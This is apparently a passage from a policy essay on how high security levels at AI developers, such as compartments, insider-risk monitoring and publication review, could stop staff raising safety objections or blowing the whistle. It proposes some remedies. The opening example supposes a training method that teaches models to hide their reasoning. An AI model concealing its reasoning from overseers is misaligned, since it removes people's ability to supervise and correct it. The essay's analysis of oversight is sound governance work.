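### Objecting from inside a compartment

Suppose Dr Chen suspects that the recipe teaches models to hide their reasoning. Without compartments, she could read it and check. At level 3, the summary she receives leaves out the techniques, so she would have to persuade someone in ALPINE to look. At level 5, she would not know whom to ask. A company's most valuable secret can also be its most serious safety problem if it is a method that makes models harder to supervise. The rules that protect such a method from spies also hide it from most of the colleagues who might object.

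RAND acknowledges that the higher levels could harm productivity, collaboration and company culture, but it does not discuss how they would affect dissent about safety. The reporting channel at level 2 is for security concerns, so an engineer could use it to report a manager who shares passwords. The company's interpretation of "security" would determine whether she could also use it to report a manager who launches a model after a failed safety test.

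Outside reporting would become much harder at level 4. The insider-risk team can read what staff write to each other. The company could use hidden markers in documents, and copies with small deliberate changes, to identify a whistleblower as easily as a spy. It could also use its review of publications to delay a paper that embarrasses it. Level 5 bans discussing insights outside secure areas, with no exception for conversations with a lawyer or a regulator, so an employee could break the company's rule by making a disclosure that the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects.

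Security teams may also come to see critics as risks. RAND's 2024 report warns that a foreign agent can pose as a sympathiser when approaching an employee who wants the company to be more open or AI progress to slow down. The warning about recruiters' methods is sensible, but holding those views is a poor test for likely recruits, since it could flag everyone who signed "Pacing the Frontier".

The draft standard creates a similar danger. For its insider-threat programme, Thiergart and colleagues reproduce official US guidance that some insider crimes follow "disgruntled behavior and conflicts with coworkers". They add that the company should be able to suspend a person's access when signs of risk appear. An engineer who has objected to several launches may well seem disgruntled and be in conflict with her colleagues. If security suspends her access, she also loses the evidence she would need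 to support another objection.

Some of the strict measures could help people who raise safety objections. Under a two-person rule, a second person has seen the same events and can confirm the objector's account. Someone covering for a colleague on compulsory holiday might discover a falsified test as well as a theft. At level 4, RAND would have companies keep critical security records on media that nobody can overwrite, and a developer could store its safety test results the same way.

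The ban on belonging to more than one top compartment is harder to reconcile with safety review, because someone has to see enough of a model to judge whether it is safe as a whole, and the compartments exist to prevent anyone from seeing everything. A developer could have a few reviewers read the material inside each secure area and take out only their conclusions. It could also provide a room where staff may speak to a cleared lawyer or an official without the insider-risk team listening.
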